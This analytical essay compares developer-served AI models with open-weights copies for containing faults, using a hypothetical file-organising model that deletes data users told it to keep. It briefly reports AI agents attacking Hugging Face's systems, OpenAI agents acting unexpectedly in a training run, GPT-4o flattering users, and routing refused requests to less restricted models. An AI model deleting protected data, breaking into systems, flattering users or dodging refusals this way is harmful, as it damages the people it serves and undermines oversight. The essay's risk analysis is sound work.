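A developer that serves its own model can usually end the harm from a fault much sooner than the holders of a million separate copies. How much that helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. But separate copies protect better against the developer's own mistakes, refusals and outages.

### One fault in a million deployments

Suppose a model organises files for businesses in a million deployments. In one rare situation, perhaps when two folders have almost the same name, it deletes data that the user told it to keep. This happens about 100 times a day across all deployments, so the average deployment has the problem about once every 27 years.

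The table compares a model that the developer serves with an open-weights model that each business runs itself. The times start when somebody identifies the fault. As in the earlier harm estimate, a central repair takes an hour, and 70% of separate copies eventually get the fix, half of those within 30 days.

| | Served by the developer | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The developer, if it checks its logs or connects the complaints | Individual businesses, which rarely see more than one loss each |
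| Who can act | The developer, for everyone | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Faulty deployments after 1 hour | None | About 999,000 |
| Faulty deployments after 1 week | None | About 895,000 |
| Faulty deployments after 1 year | None | About 300,000 |
| Further deletions in that year | About 4 | About 14,000 |

Neither repair brings back files that the model has already deleted. A business that loses a single folder may blame an employee and never report the loss.

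The company that builds the file-organising product can reduce the damage in either case. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of the publishing software Drupal points out that the surrounding system determines whether an AI agent may delete something, whether the deletion can be undone and whether it is recorded. If the product kept deleted files for 30 days, businesses that noticed in time could restore them, no matter who held the weights.

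### When the fault takes 60 days to find

The earlier estimate assumed that somebody detected the fault after one day. A rare deletion could easily go unnoticed for much longer. With detection after 60 days and everything else unchanged, the average exposure of each copy becomes:

| Detection after | Served by the developer | Separate copies | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.04 days | About 141 days | About 135 | About 140 days |
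| 60 days | 60.04 days | About 200 days | About 3 | About 140 days |

Central repair still avoids about 14,000 deletions. But users of the served model now suffer about 6,000 deletions instead of about 100, and nearly all of them happen before the developer knows anything is wrong.

Monitoring therefore matters far more to a central operator than faster repair. Finding the fault after 30 days instead of 60 would halve the harm, while cutting the repair from an hour to 35 seconds would reduce it by less than 0.1%. For separate copies, finding the fault 30 days sooner would cut the harm by only about 15%, because most of the harm occurs after detection.

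The developer could look for this fault by reviewing a random 1% of its model's deletions. Reviewers would see about one wrongful deletion a day, though they would also have to recognise it as wrong. A 60-day delay also affects how long the product should keep deleted files. If it kept them for 30 days, about half of the 6,000 would be permanently lost by the time the developer could warn anyone.

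Delays this long happen. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first unexpected activity by agents in an OpenAI training run to 8 May 2026. OpenAI responded 57 days later, on 4 July, after the activity had caused an outage. Because the agents were in OpenAI's own research systems, the company could have intervened earlier, without contacting outside owners, if it had understood what was happening.

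The comparison so far assumes that both groups notice the fault on the same day. Holders of open weights might notice sooner, since any researcher can test the model without the developer's permission. But even if they found the fault after one day and the developer found it after 60, separate copies would have more than twice the exposure, because so many holders never install the fix. Exposure would be equal only if about 95% of copies eventually got the fix.

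### What a central operator can do, and may not do

The main advantage of central control is that it reaches people who would never act for themselves. In the one-day example, most of the harm comes from copies that nobody ever fixes. A single decision by the developer prevents that harm, and nobody has to read a warning or test a new version first.

Logs kept in one place also help after the repair, because the developer can use them to tell each customer which files to restore. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* adds that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse and maintain safeguards, and that an identifiable party can be held accountable when something goes wrong.

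All of this depends on the operator using its control well. The operator may act slowly, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. It may also make a bad decision, which reaches everyone as easily as a good one, as happened when GPT-4o began flattering its users.

An operator may also be unwilling to act. A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a popular model, and may persuade itself that a rare fault doesn't justify the disruption. OpenMined also lists the opposite problem, where a provider may refuse a legitimate request, change its policy for commercial reasons or retire a model that customers still need. A customer who disagrees can complain or leave, but can't overrule the decision.

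### The case for separate copies

Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep using a version that works. A hospital that has spent months testing a model, for example, can stay with it after the developer releases a new one or stops supporting the old one.

Separate copies also slow the spread of a bad update. An update to a served model can reach a million deployments in a day. If holders of open weights adopted new versions at the pace assumed for repairs, only about 105,000 would have the bad version after a week, and the rest could still avoid it. However, a central operator can get much of this protection by releasing updates in stages, and slow adoption also delays good updates.

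Outsiders can also find and repair faults. This works less well than it does for ordinary open-source software, because a model's weights are billions of numbers and nobody can find a fault by reading them. Researchers can still test the model as much as they like, retrain it and publish the result. Other holders then have to install that version, so an outside repair spreads no faster than the developer's own.

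The most convincing argument for releasing weights is that no single order or outage can stop every copy. According to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026), the Chinese company Z.ai began rolling out its model GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The weights were on Hugging Face from 16 June, and NVIDIA also began serving the model on 2 July. A government could order any of these companies to stop, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

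This protection can be worth more than a fast repair when a fault is rare. Suppose each wrongful deletion costs $1,000, and each day without the model costs a deployment $1. Central repair saves about $14 million by preventing 14,000 deletions, but an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost the million deployments $18 million. Central repair becomes the better choice if each deletion costs more than about $1,300, or if most customers can switch to another model during the suspension.

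### Hugging Face's breach investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed a model that no outside company could restrict. AI agents had broken into part of its systems, and its security team wanted to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyze the attack log with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days the team says it would usually take, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

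Some accounts of the case make claims that Hugging Face did not. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face says its monitoring system, which also uses language models, detected the attack, and mentions using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face didn't name them.

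David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the case to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face has a stake in this account because its business is built on open models. A statement by OpenAI (2026) supports part of the account, saying that Hugging Face was already using its own open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. The statement doesn't confirm that commercial models had refused. OpenAI also disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing with fewer restrictions on hacking than usual. The victim therefore used a model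 outside any central developer's control to investigate an attack that a central developer had failed to contain.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. A provider can therefore lift a block for people it trusts, but Hugging Face did not have this access when it needed it.

The case is good evidence that a separate copy can keep important work going when a provider refuses. It is weaker evidence of how much harm this prevents, since Hugging Face hasn't said how long the refusals delayed the work or what the attackers could have done in that time. Attackers can also use a separate copy to avoid a provider's refusals, as the US standards agency NIST (2026) points out in its evaluation of GLM-5.2.

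### Many copies, one flaw

Many copies of one model don't provide diversity. If a business asked three copies of the file-organising model to vote on each deletion, all three could approve the same mistaken deletion. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such agreement can look like a sign of reliability, so the vote might make the business more confident in a mistake.

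Models from different developers share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to check how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
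| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a maker raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement remained even when models shared neither. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

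Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about "excess" agreement can change drastically with the choice of baseline, models and questions. The shared errors still happen, whatever their cause, but the size of the gap in the table is only a rough guide.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

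Majority voting cut failures by about two-thirds in a test of programs written by AI coding agents. Over a million random tests in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once.

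None of these studies measured rare actions such as deleting the wrong folder. A fault caused by one developer's training method might be absent from every other model, but a fault caused by an ambiguous instruction might affect them all. To find out whether its second model shares a fault, a business has to test that model in the situation where the first one failed.

### Mixed arrangements

Customers of a served model can get some of the benefits of a separate copy by pinning a version, or staying on one release until they choose to move. Pinning protects them from bad updates but also delays repairs. If 20% of the million deployments were pinned and moved as slowly as holders of separate copies do, average exposure with one-day detection would rise from about 1 day to about 29. Because the developer still controls the servers, it could retire the faulty version 30 days after detection.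 That would reduce the average to about 6 days and still give customers a month to test the replacement.

Pinning works only if the version stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of questions about applying complicated rules. Its accuracy rose from 89.7% in March 2026 to 98.5% in April under the same model name, although Anthropic had announced no new version. Anthropic may have changed something on its servers, or the difference may be partly chance. A customer who depends on stable behaviour needs to know about improvements as well as declines.

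Another compromise is for a hosting company to run an open-weight model on its servers. The host can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, and customers who disagree with its decision can move the same model to another host or run it themselves. But customers can also do this to keep using the faulty version, which makes the repair less effective. A hosted copy might not have suited Hugging Face, which wanted to keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own machines.

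Keeping a different model as a fallback helps most when the main one is unavailable. It helps less when the main model behaves wrongly, because the second may make the same mistake, though careful selection might reduce that risk. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models were by compressing pairs of their answers together, since answers with shared patterns compress into less space. After a correction for simple differences in the characters used, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

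A fallback can also weaken safeguards. OpenMined warns that if a product automatically sends a refused request to another model, a user can get around the restrictions by finding the least restricted model in the group. Hugging Face had a good reason to do much the same thing, but developers can't assume that every user does. It would be safer for a product to switch models automatically when one is down and ask a person to decide when one refuses.

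For the file-deletion fault, the best second check may be an ordinary program rather than an AI model. A program that refuses to delete anything in a protected folder can have its own bugs, but it can't inherit a mistake the model learned in training. It also works equally well whether the weights are on the developer's servers or the customer's.
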